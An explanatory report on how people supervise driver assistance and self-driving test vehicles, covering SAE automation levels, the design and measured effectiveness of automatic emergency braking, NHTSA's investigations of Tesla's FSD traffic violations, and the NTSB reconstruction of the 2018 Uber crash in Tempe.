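# Human supervision in driver assistance and in self-driving test vehicles

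## Who drives and who watches

In human supervision of driving automation, a person watches a machine drive a car and corrects its errors. Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads employ people to do this. Owners of many ordinary cars do it too, because their cars can steer and hold a speed for long stretches but still miss some hazards. With other devices, the person drives and the machine brakes or steers briefly when a crash is near. The work of the person behind the wheel differs greatly between these kinds of cars, although they look much alike in traffic.

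### The parts of the driving task

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers, prepared with the International Organization for Standardization. The taxonomy divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into six subtasks. The four that matter here are steering, controlling speed, watching the road, and responding to what appears on it. The other two are planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. The list excludes choosing a destination and a route, since a person can do that before the car moves.

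For SAE International, watching the road includes detecting an object or event, recognising and classifying it, and preparing a response. A system can take over steering and speed without doing all of this. To keep a car in its lane behind another car, it has to detect the lane markings and the vehicle in front, and it may detect little else. Noticing that a child behind a parked van is about to run out is much harder, though SAE counts it as part of the same subtask.

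SAE International reserves the term "driving automation" for systems that work on a sustained basis, which means they keep performing their part of the driving task from one event to the next, and also when nothing is happening. Systems that act only in an emergency do not qualify. Neither does conventional cruise control, because it holds a set speed regardless of the traffic ahead.

### Three arrangements, one pedestrian

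Suppose a car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans 40 metres ahead. If hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second each second (an assumed figure, reasonable for a dry road), it needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 26 metres, so a person or the car itself has a little under two seconds to start braking.

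In the most familiar arrangement, the person drives and a crash-avoidance system stands by. The driver must watch for pedestrians and brake for them. If the driver is looking at a phone, automatic emergency braking (AEB) may brake when it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted enough. The driver need not supervise AEB, or even know that the car has it. SAE International holds that AEB does not change the driver's role, because it intervenes only momentarily. If an inattentive driver does not see a pedestrian and AEB also fails to detect them, the outcome is the same as in a car without AEB, provided the driver had not been counting on it.

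Partial automation, or Level 2, reverses this arrangement. The owner switches on a system that steers and controls speed continuously, and then has to supervise it. SAE International defines supervising as monitoring the system's performance, responding to its inappropriate actions and otherwise completing the driving task. SAE International also says a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the system may or may not brake for the pedestrian. The owner therefore has to spot the pedestrian just as an ordinary driver would, but also has to wonder whether the car is about to brake by itself. Waiting to find out uses up part of the two seconds.

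An owner who uses a Level 2 system on a city street may be taking it outside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its manufacturer designed it to work. For many driver-support features, that domain might be a motorway with controlled access, where pedestrians should not appear. SAE International expects Level 3 and 4 systems to refuse to operate outside their domains, but it does not require this at Level 2, where the driver decides when using the system is appropriate. The owner may therefore have to catch the system's error as well as his own mistake in switching it on.

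The remaining arrangement is used to test automated driving systems (ADS) during development. An ADS is designed to do the whole driving task, including watching the road, within stated conditions. While a company is still testing one, it puts a trained employee in the driver's seat. This report's sources call that person a safety driver, a safety operator or an in-vehicle fallback test driver; this report uses "test driver". The ADS is supposed to detect a pedestrian and brake. If it does not, the test driver has to notice and brake in the time that remains. The Uber car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a test driver.

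The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary guide from an industry group, gives the test driver the duties of anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs. Anticipating a failure is the harder duty. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) describes the same duty, based on interviews with 26 test drivers from eight Chinese companies. The drivers had to assess the risk of each situation as it unfolded, judge whether the vehicle could handle it alone, and take over before the danger arrived. Test drivers make this judgment many times an hour, and usually the right decision is not to intervene.

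| | Person drives, crash-avoidance system corrects | Level 2 system steers, owner supervises | ADS under test drives, employee supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts by default | The driver | The system steers and controls speed; the owner watches the road | The ADS does the whole driving task |
| Who must detect the error | The crash-avoidance system, when the driver errs | The owner, when the system errs | The test driver, when the ADS errs |
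| What happens if the supervisor does nothing | The driver's error runs its course | The car drives on towards the pedestrian, unless AEB steps in | The ADS carries its error through |
| Who chose and prepared the person | A licensing authority tested the driver | Nobody beyond the licensing authority; the owner bought the car and may have read the manual | The testing company selected and trained the employee |

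Test drivers and drivers of Level 2 cars have nearly the same task on the road, but the bottom row shows that they differ in screening and training. The consortium expects a company to screen its test drivers and teach them what its sensors do badly. Anyone who owns or borrows a Level 2 car can supervise it without such screening or training.

### Takeovers and silent failures

A takeover is the moment when a person takes back steering, braking or both from the machine. "Disengagement" is a broader term for the end of automated driving during a trip, which can also happen because a test is over or the test driver wants a rest. Under California's testing rules, the word covers only cases in which the technology fails or safety requires the test driver to take control. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium found everyday usage so loose that it dropped the term.

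Some takeovers begin with a warning. Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, simulated such a sequence for traffic passing motorway roadworks. In their model of a Level 3 car, the system alerts the driver and allows a fixed time to respond. If no response comes, the car brakes steadily to a stop. If the driver does respond, driving performance may still start below its normal level and recover at a constant rate:

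A(t₀ + t) = min(1, A₀ + rt)

Here t₀ is the moment of takeover, A₀ is the driver's performance at that moment on a scale from 0 to 1, r is the rate of recovery and t is the time elapsed since takeover. A driver who was paying attention throughout may start at 1. One who starts at 0.6 and recovers by 0.1 a second, for example, takes four seconds to reach full performance. The straight line is a modelling convenience, since real drivers will not recover at a constant rate. The ten seconds' notice and the braking rate of 3 m/s² that Xu and colleagues give as typical settings are conveniences too. The model does show that a driver can have their hands on the wheel before they are fit to drive, which is easy to miss in the word "takeover".

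Ten seconds' warning does not help with the pedestrian, because the scene lasts two seconds and a system that has failed to detect a person has nothing to trigger an alarm. This is a silent failure, a machine error that occurs without any warning to the person supervising. SAE International does not define the term. The closest it comes is a brief mention of "undiagnosed" system errors, which it counts among the events that somebody has to detect and respond to.

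SAE International's definition of a system failure covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera that stops a system from reliably finding the lane markings. It expressly excludes passing lapses by a Level 1 or Level 2 feature that stem from the limits of its design. If a Level 2 system was never able to recognise a pedestrian emerging from between vans, a car that drives straight at one has not failed under this definition. It has worked as designed, and the owner was supposed to know its limits. The distinction makes sense for engineers sorting out faulty parts, but it doesn't help the person in the driver's seat, who can't tell a design limit from a hidden fault when the car does not slow down.

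### Levels describe the intended product

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to how a system's design divides the work. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, even if the car has AEB. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, but the driver supervises at both levels. From Level 3 upwards the system is an ADS and does the entire task while it is engaged. If the ADS cannot continue, a Level 3 system may need a person to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself, and anyone on board is a passenger. A Level 5 system is not restricted to a particular operational design domain.

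SAE International bases a system's level on what the manufacturer intends for the finished product. It states that classifying a Level 4 prototype as Level 2 because an attentive test driver is at the wheel is incorrect, since the finished product will have no test driver, even though the prototype looks like a Level 2 car from the pavement. Manufacturers assign the levels because no set of tests could establish conclusively which level a system has reached. SAE International applies the same logic to people, so a driver who ignores the road while a Level 1 system controls the speed still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it.

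Road testing with a test driver is normal even for Level 5 prototypes. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers prototypes of Levels 3, 4 and 5. When Chu and colleagues did their interviews, in 2022, Chinese law required a human supervisor in every public road test regardless of level. If supervision determined the level, all of these vehicles would drop to Level 2, and the labels would be useless for development because nobody could tell from them what the makers were trying to build. Because the level instead reflects what the makers intend to build, it doesn't measure how well a system drives today or how often a person has to rescue it, and a poor Level 4 prototype may need more rescuing than a good Level 2 product.

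Level 3 introduces a person who is easy to confuse with a test driver. SAE International calls this person the fallback-ready user, meaning someone in a car with an engaged Level 3 system who is qualified to drive and will respond when the system issues a request to intervene. SAE International does not require this user to supervise the system, only to be receptive, in the way that a person can hear a fire alarm and act on it without having watched it. The user should also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to the left, but need not notice the glass falling out of a mirror.

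A Level 3 ADS has to give its user notice to take over, and it should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. This works when a traffic jam is clearing or a radar has begun to fail, but a pedestrian in the car's path requires a faster response. SAE International counts urgent responses to other road users as part of an ADS's normal operation, so a Level 3 car has to brake for the pedestrian itself, while its user is allowed to look elsewhere.

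Test drivers are needed because a prototype may not yet do everything its level of automation requires, and it may fail to alert the driver in time. Chu and colleagues' interviewees said that Level 3 prototypes handed control back when they met a situation they could not manage, while Level 4 prototypes put themselves into a safe state, for example by pulling over. Neither kind could handle everything on public roads, so the test driver had to watch both. A fallback-ready user may relax when there is no alarm, but a test driver cannot take its absence as a sign that the vehicle is coping.

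### Consumer cars on both sides of the line

Some systems in cars on sale correct the driver, while others need the driver to correct them, so this difference in roles doesn't separate cars on sale from cars under test. AEB and Level 2 systems are often sold in the same car. With only AEB active, the owner drives and the system intervenes when the owner makes an error. Once the owner switches on the Level 2 system, the owner has to watch for its errors and correct them, although AEB may still intervene if the owner fails to. Both kinds of product are commonly called "advanced driver assistance systems", a term that SAE International rejects as too broad for technical use.

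Many people supervise driver assistance in their own cars. Xu and colleagues cite Chinese government data indicating that 42.4 percent of new passenger cars sold by the first half of 2023 had Level 2 functions. There are far fewer test drivers, even worldwide. Any weakness people have as supervisors, such as automation complacency, therefore affects far more road users through consumer cars than through prototypes.

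Many buyers do not know that they have to supervise the car. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Harms and colleagues that before the first car with a Level 3 system entered the European market, 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. The same research found that drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist". Kim and colleagues expect newer Level 2 systems to add to the confusion, since some let the driver take both hands off the wheel and some change lanes without a command from the driver. Such a car may feel to the driver just like a Level 3 car, in which looking away is allowed.

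Researchers who study these systems also make mistakes about the levels. In their background section, Chu and colleagues say that Level 3 drivers must monitor continuously, but SAE International removes that duty at Level 3. Kim and colleagues place lane keeping assistance under Level 1, though SAE International lists it among the features its levels exclude. A buyer with an owner's manual is unlikely to do better than these researchers.

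## How driver assistance corrects driver errors, and where it relies on the driver

AEB and Level 2 systems often share a camera and a radar, but a hazard those sensors miss matters far more when the Level 2 system is on.

### From detection to braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) checks for likely collisions many times a second. A camera behind the windscreen, usually with a radar in the nose of the car, detects objects ahead, and software sorts them into vehicles, pedestrians and roadside clutter. The software tracks each object from one image to the next to estimate how fast it is moving and whether it is in the car's path, then predicts whether the car will hit it. If a collision looks likely, the car warns the driver with a sound or a flashing light, and if the driver still does not react enough, it brakes. Some systems brake gently before they brake hard, and many add force when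 the driver presses the brake pedal too softly.

The prediction rests largely on time to collision, the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

The closing speed is how fast the gap to the car ahead is shrinking. If the car ahead is stationary, the closing speed equals the approaching car's speed. The table gives figures for approaches at 30 and 50 mph, assuming braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier pedestrian example, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning. A wet road would lengthen every distance.

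| | 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 50 mph (22.4 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 13 m | 36 m |
| Time to collision when braking must start | 1.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Distance covered while the driver responds | 20 m | 34 m |
| Time to collision when a warning must come | 2.5 s | 3.1 s |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 mph needs nearly three times as much road to stop as a car at 30 mph. Suppose automatic emergency braking starts one second before each car would hit an obstacle. The car at 30 mph stops just short. The car at 50 mph hits at about 31 mph, but it has still lost more than 60 percent of its kinetic energy.

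Time to collision does not always show that a car is following too closely. If one car is 30 metres behind another and both are doing 50 mph, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite even though the rear car is following much too closely. If the car in front brakes hard, the time to collision drops to a couple of seconds almost at once. Designers therefore also take into account whether the vehicle ahead is slowing.

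### Why AEB can afford to wait

A driver can often swerve around an obstacle after it has become too late to brake for it. Moving two metres sideways at a brisk acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, while the time needed for braking rises with speed. So at 50 mph, a driver 1.6 seconds from reaching a slow lorry may be about to overtake it. If automatic emergency braking activated at that point, it would sometimes brake a car whose driver was in control, with other traffic close behind.

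The designer's choice can be put as a rule. Let p be the probability that a crash will follow if the car does not brake, H the harm that braking would prevent and F the harm that needless braking would cause. Braking is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F ÷ (F + H)

If a crash is 20 times as harmful as a false stop, the car should brake once p, the probability of a crash without intervention, passes about 5 percent. Three seconds ahead of an obstacle, p is usually far lower because the driver will almost always brake or steer in time. If one such approach in 10,000 ends in a crash, p is 0.01 percent. By one second before impact, most drivers who were going to react have done so, and p is much higher if the driver still hasn't. Waiting leaves less distance for braking, but it gives much better evidence that the driver has made a mistake.

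A designer who has to choose between missed hazards and false braking has good reason to accept missed hazards. When AEB misses a hazard, as in the pedestrian example, most drivers are no worse off than without it, while false braking creates a new danger. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, stepped up an investigation covering nearly three million Hondas after owners complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way.

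That reasoning does not hold when the machine is driving. The probability p was tiny at three seconds only because a competent person was already dealing with the obstacle. Without that person, the same obstacle at the same distance leads to a crash nearly every time, unless the machine brakes or a supervisor steps in.

As an invented example, suppose a driver meets 100,000 hazards that call for braking and handles all but 10. AEB that catches half of those 10 is a good safety device. But if a machine that catches half of all hazards is in charge of the braking, it misses 50,000, and its supervisor would have to catch 49,990 of them to match the unaided driver. A much better machine that misses only 100 still needs a supervisor who catches 90, and those 90 will be scattered through long periods of uneventful driving. Making the machine brake more readily would reduce the misses but cause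 more false stops, so engineers have to improve its perception instead of only changing the braking threshold.

### What AEB has achieved

The largest American analysis comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its January 2025 study covered about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and matched them with police crash reports from more than a dozen states. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead by 46 percent in 2015 to 2017 models and by 52 percent in 2021 to 2023 models.

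Nobody hands out AEB at random, so cars that have it may also have more careful owners or cover fewer miles. Studies of this type deal with the problem by comparing two sorts of crash within each group of cars: crashes that AEB should prevent, and control crashes that it should not affect, commonly those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. The estimate is

effectiveness = 1 − (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)

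where a and b are the relevant and control crashes of cars with AEB, and c and d are those of cars without it. With 260 relevant crashes per 1,000 controls in the first group and 500 per 1,000 in the second, AEB would get credit for a reduction of 48 percent.

The weak point is the assumption that AEB does not affect the number of control crashes. In *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (2017), however, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found that cars with both a warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 50 percent less often but were hit from behind 20 percent more often. An increase of that size in the control crashes would make a true reduction of 40 percent look like 50 percent. Cicchino's own figure avoids this problem because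 she counted crashes per insured vehicle per year. The two methods give similar results, so the effect on rear-end crashes is about as well established as any finding in this field.

Insurance claims show smaller gains. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, has reported that front AEB reduces claims for damage to other people's vehicles by 14 percent and claims for injuries to people in them by 24 percent. Smaller gains are to be expected because such claims also cover scrapes in car parks and collisions at junctions, which AEB does little to prevent.

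The evidence on pedestrians is weaker. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Cicchino found that AEB with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent. She found no sign of a benefit on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. PARTS reported a 9 percent reduction in frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists. Different definitions alone can't explain the gap between 9 and 27 percent, and a figure nearer the bottom of that range is a safer assumption for planning.

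In April 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on most new cars and light trucks from September 2029. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, objected that cars would have to brake much earlier than drivers expect and would get hit from behind. The objection has some force, because at 62 mph, on the braking assumption above, the car has to start braking two seconds before impact, more than a second before a driver would run out of room to swerve. Cicchino's 20 percent figure also supports it, although her numbers suggest that the crashes AEB prevents outweigh the ones it causes. The alliance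 sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule. In March 2026, Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* still gave 2029 as the rule's starting date.

### What a Level 2 system leaves to its owner

A Level 2 system detects the lane markings and makes continual small steering corrections. Its adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind a slower vehicle. Owners' manuals list known limits, including faded or missing markings, tight bends, vehicles that cut in at short range, low sun and heavy rain. Many also warn that the system may not react to a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling fast. Radar picks up so many harmless stationary objects, such as signs and bridges, that designers have often filtered out stationary objects to avoid false braking.

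Adaptive cruise control also does not brake as hard as a person can. Its international standard limits average braking at motorway speeds to 3.5 m/s², half the rate assumed above. Stopping from 50 mph at 3.5 m/s² takes 71 metres.

When a Level 2 car approaches a stationary queue at 50 mph, a system that has detected the queue must start braking 71 metres away, even using its full permitted braking. The owner can brake twice as hard but needs 1.5 seconds to respond, so must decide to brake by 69 metres. An owner who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore has about a tenth of a second to conclude that it won't. Many systems start to slow earlier and more gently, which gives the owner a better clue, and AEB may still help at the end. Even so, a careful owner will sometimes have to brake when the system would have stopped in time.

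### Level 2 has no clear safety record of its own

IIHS and HLDI found no convincing evidence that cars with Level 2, which continuously controls steering and speed, crash less than similar cars with only AEB and other crash-avoidance systems. Their studies of Nissan and BMW cars, announced in July 2024, used insurance claims and police-reported crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, described partial automation as a convenience, like power windows and heated seats.

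One reason is that rear-end collisions are the most common crash that adaptive cruise control might prevent, and AEB already prevents those that are easiest to avoid. Another is that people may use the system mostly on motorways, where they crash less often per mile. If owners switch it on for a fifth of their miles, and those miles account for only a tenth of their crashes, a 30 percent reduction in those crashes would lower the total by just 3 percent. A change that small is hard to detect in claims data that do not record whether the system was on.

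Changes in driver behaviour may also cancel out some of the benefit. IIHS researchers who followed drivers in the Boston area reported in 2021 that the drivers were 24 percent more likely to exceed the speed limit on motorways when these systems were on. Drivers may also pay less attention. The null result is consistent with several explanations, including that the technology helps attentive owners and harms inattentive ones about equally.

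Tesla publishes much more favourable figures for miles driven per crash with its systems in use, but these are not like-for-like comparisons. Tesla's cars are newer than the average American car. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and they take over when a situation looks difficult. The resulting crash rate therefore measures the car and driver together, on roads the driver chose.

### Running red lights under supervision

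Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that does much more than keep a car centred in a motorway lane. It steers through city junctions, responds to traffic lights and makes turns, so it can fail in many more ways. Owners can subscribe for 99 dollars a month, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations, covering about 2.88 million cars. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports describing 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports came from owners, and the rest came from the press and from crash reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order.

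Two kinds of error are the most common. In one, the car goes through a red light. NHTSA had 18 complaints and a media report about red lights, and six reports of crashes in which a Tesla entered a junction against the signal and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. In at least some cases, the car seems to have stopped properly and then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to the investigators that the fault was repeatable.

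In the other kind, the car enters a lane meant for oncoming traffic while turning, crosses a double yellow line into one, or turns into a road past wrong-way signs. NHTSA had 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports about this. In a smaller group of reports, cars went straight from a turn lane or turned from a lane marked for going straight.

These numbers don't show how often FSD breaks the law. Owners file complaints voluntarily, many incidents go unreported, and the opening document gives no mileage. According to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026), Tesla has claimed more than eight billion miles of driving with FSD, but dividing the 58 reports by that figure would give a complaint rate rather than an error rate. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for month-by-month mileage with FSD on and off.

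### Whether the driver had time

An attentive driver has a fair chance of correcting some of these errors. In one complaint on NHTSA's list for the investigation, a driver reported that the car held about 70 mph towards a red light. The driver sensed that something was wrong and stopped the car at the junction, with fast traffic crossing ahead, and wrote that reacting a second later could have been too late. Nobody has verified the account, but the timing is plausible. A comfortable stop from 70 mph at 3.5 m/s² must begin 140 metres away, while a driver with a 1.5-second response must act by about 117 metres. That leaves about 0.7 seconds between the first sign that the car is not braking and the last moment to act.

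Other errors leave the driver much less time. For example, a car may stop at a red light and then pull away while it is still red. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the crossing traffic is 10 metres beyond the stop line, the driver must be braking within 2.8 seconds. Allowing 1.5 seconds for the driver's response leaves 1.3 seconds to realise that the car has moved off. That is enough for a driver who is watching the signal, but not for one who has glanced at a passenger, as people waiting at red lights do.

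A sudden move into the opposing lane is worse still. If both vehicles are travelling at 40 mph, the gap closes at about 36 metres a second, so an oncoming car 100 metres away is 2.8 seconds from impact. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond and about 0.9 to steer back, which leaves about 0.4 seconds to notice the problem. NHTSA said that some of the reported lane changes appeared to give the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene. People who complained about red lights and wrong lanes also said that FSD had given no warning of what it was about to do, which makes these silent failures in the sense used here.

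The agency accepts that a Level 2 driver is responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic law. Its inquiry centres on whether some of FSD's unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" by happening too fast for the driver to intervene. If they do, telling owners to pay attention cannot fix the defect, because an attentive owner would have crashed too.

Drivers can also miss errors that leave them plenty of time to react. In late 2026 the Belgian mobility organisation johanna.be tested FSD on local streets. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, the system exceeded the limit in 55 percent of the 30 km/h zones tested, averaging 44 km/h. In 90 percent of those zones the screen showed the wrong limit, displaying 50 even when the system had correctly read a 30 sign moments before, so a driver who trusted the screen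 would have no reason to intervene. On one drive the car tried four times to overtake the same cyclist, which Belgian law forbids on such streets, and the supervising driver aborted every attempt. The published account comes from a cyclists' lobby, which has a stake in the matter, but the errors it describes are easy to check.

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns poor visibility. Unlike in the red-light cases, FSD has an alert for this problem: it is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust is blinding its cameras and warn the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall, based on nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The analysis is meant to assess whether the alert gives drivers enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). Jalopnik quotes the agency as saying that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system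 either did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla changed the detection software after the pedestrian's death, but the analysis found that the change would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

### Tesla's reply, and the position in late 2026

Reuters (2025) reported that Tesla did not immediately comment when the traffic-violation investigation opened, though the company released an FSD update the same week. NHTSA understood that Tesla had also acted to fix the problem at the Joppa junction. NHTSA's opening document records Tesla's standing position that FSD is a Level 2 system and requires a fully attentive driver who is engaged in the driving task at all times. That position settles who is responsible, but not whether a fully attentive driver could have prevented the crashes.

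NHTSA put that question to Tesla on 3 December 2025. By then it had 80 reports (62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports). That was 38 percent more than the earlier 58 reports, not the 60 percent jump in violations that Electrek described. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires Tesla to say, for every incident with a known or alleged crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. Tesla must also supply a timeline for each, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, of what the system perceived, planned and showed the driver, and how the driver used the pedals and the wheel. These timelines could replace the rough arithmetic above with measured times.

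Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but a week earlier it asked for more time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) lists the reasons: the holidays, two other large concurrent NHTSA requests, and 8,313 records still to review by hand at about 300 a day. Those records came from a keyword search and many were irrelevant, so the figure is not a count of violations. Tesla expected to process ten relevant incidents a week once it had identified them.

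NHTSA agreed to a deadline of 23 February, then extended it to 9 March for vehicle data and video. It gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its own tests and design changes, and until 17 April to provide the incident timelines and the judgment about attentive drivers. Digital Trends' timeline of Tesla investigations, which runs to October 2026, lists the opening of this investigation but no recall or other outcome.

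Crashes have continued in the meantime. Lambert (2026) reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Model 3 had killed an 82-year-old man in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and that Tesla's data confirmed driver assistance was on. The record does not show whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler Level 2 system. If it was FSD, the missed stop sign would fall within NHTSA's request, which covers FSD's responses to signs as well as signals.

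*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified three more fatal crashes in federal filings. "Engaged" may mean only that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, since a federal order requires manufacturers to report any crash that meets that condition. The driver may have taken over 20 seconds before the crash, or half a second before, too late to prevent it. The filings that could be used to distinguish these cases are partly redacted.

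## How a test vehicle relies on a person: the Uber car in Tempe

The federal filings on Tesla crashes often leave it unclear who was driving in the final seconds. Investigators of the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, had much better data. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its ADS struck Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. She died at the scene. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes, with a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data, cabin video and phone records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

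The Volvo left the factory with a crash-avoidance system called City Safety, which included a collision warning and AEB. Uber then added an ADS with its own radars, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). City Safety could correct a human driver's errors, but the ADS switched it off whenever the ADS was driving. Vasquez was then the only one who could correct the ADS's errors.

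### What the test driver had to do

The ADS worked only on routes that Uber had mapped, in this case an 11.2-mile loop that included central Tempe. It could change lanes, turn, overtake slow vehicles and stop at traffic lights. Uber capped its speed at 45 mph and ruled out testing in heavy rain and snow but allowed it at night. The NTSB considered the intended level of automation to be Level 4.

While the ADS was driving, Uber's procedures required the test driver to watch both the road and the system, hold her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard, and take over in an emergency. She could end automated driving at once by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the console.

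Uber limited event recording to one or two touches of the screen while the car was moving, but even one touch meant looking away from the road. After each takeover, the tablet displayed two icons for ten seconds, and the driver was expected to press one if she could, to mark the event as hazardous or just odd. This gave her a reason to look at the screen right after a dangerous moment.

Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the ADS had misclassified an object. The Chinese test drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed tried to take over before a situation became dangerous. Uber's rule presumably let its engineers see how the system handled more of its mistakes, but it also left drivers less time to prevent a crash.

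The ADS sounded an alert when it was about to leave the mapped area or when it detected a fault. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, so she was evidently able to respond to an alarm. However, the ADS reported no fault on that trip, and although it was failing to deal with Herzberg, it sounded no alert until a fifth of a second before the crash.

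### Five seconds of changing classifications

To predict an object's path, the ADS first classified it as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then combined a typical goal for that class with the object's recorded movement so far. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along the lane. The ADS assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and predicted that it would stay where it was. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it might still predict that one would cross if it tracked the person continuously as a pedestrian.

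Whenever the automated driving system (ADS) changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's recorded movement and started again. Because a single position gives no speed or direction, a person walking steadily across a road could register as a series of new, stationary objects.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification of Herzberg | What the ADS predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
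| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Radar detected her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Predicted travel along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating | Switched between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
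| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Predicted travel along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

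Herzberg was walking from left to right, so when the ADS planned to pass her on the right, 1.5 seconds before impact, it was planning to steer towards the place she was walking to. The small drop in speed in the table occurred because the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not because of her.

The NTSB is not quite consistent about why the ADS never classified her as a pedestrian. In describing the crash, it attributes the failure to the absence of a crosswalk, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* likewise states that the ADS could recognise pedestrians only near one. In its later analysis, the board says the system could identify pedestrians elsewhere but did not predict that they would cross. Under the first explanation, the ADS would have failed with anyone who crossed there, but under the second it might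 have coped if its sensors had settled on the right classification early enough.

Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its test drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained its drivers to look out for them. The company's software was not designed to expect them, so Uber in effect left a common hazard to the test driver.

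### Why the ADS held back from braking

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² per second. When the ADS detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the ADS checked whether the hazard was real and searched for another path, and the test driver could take over. The ADS gave her no alert at this stage, though IEEE Spectrum reported that it did.

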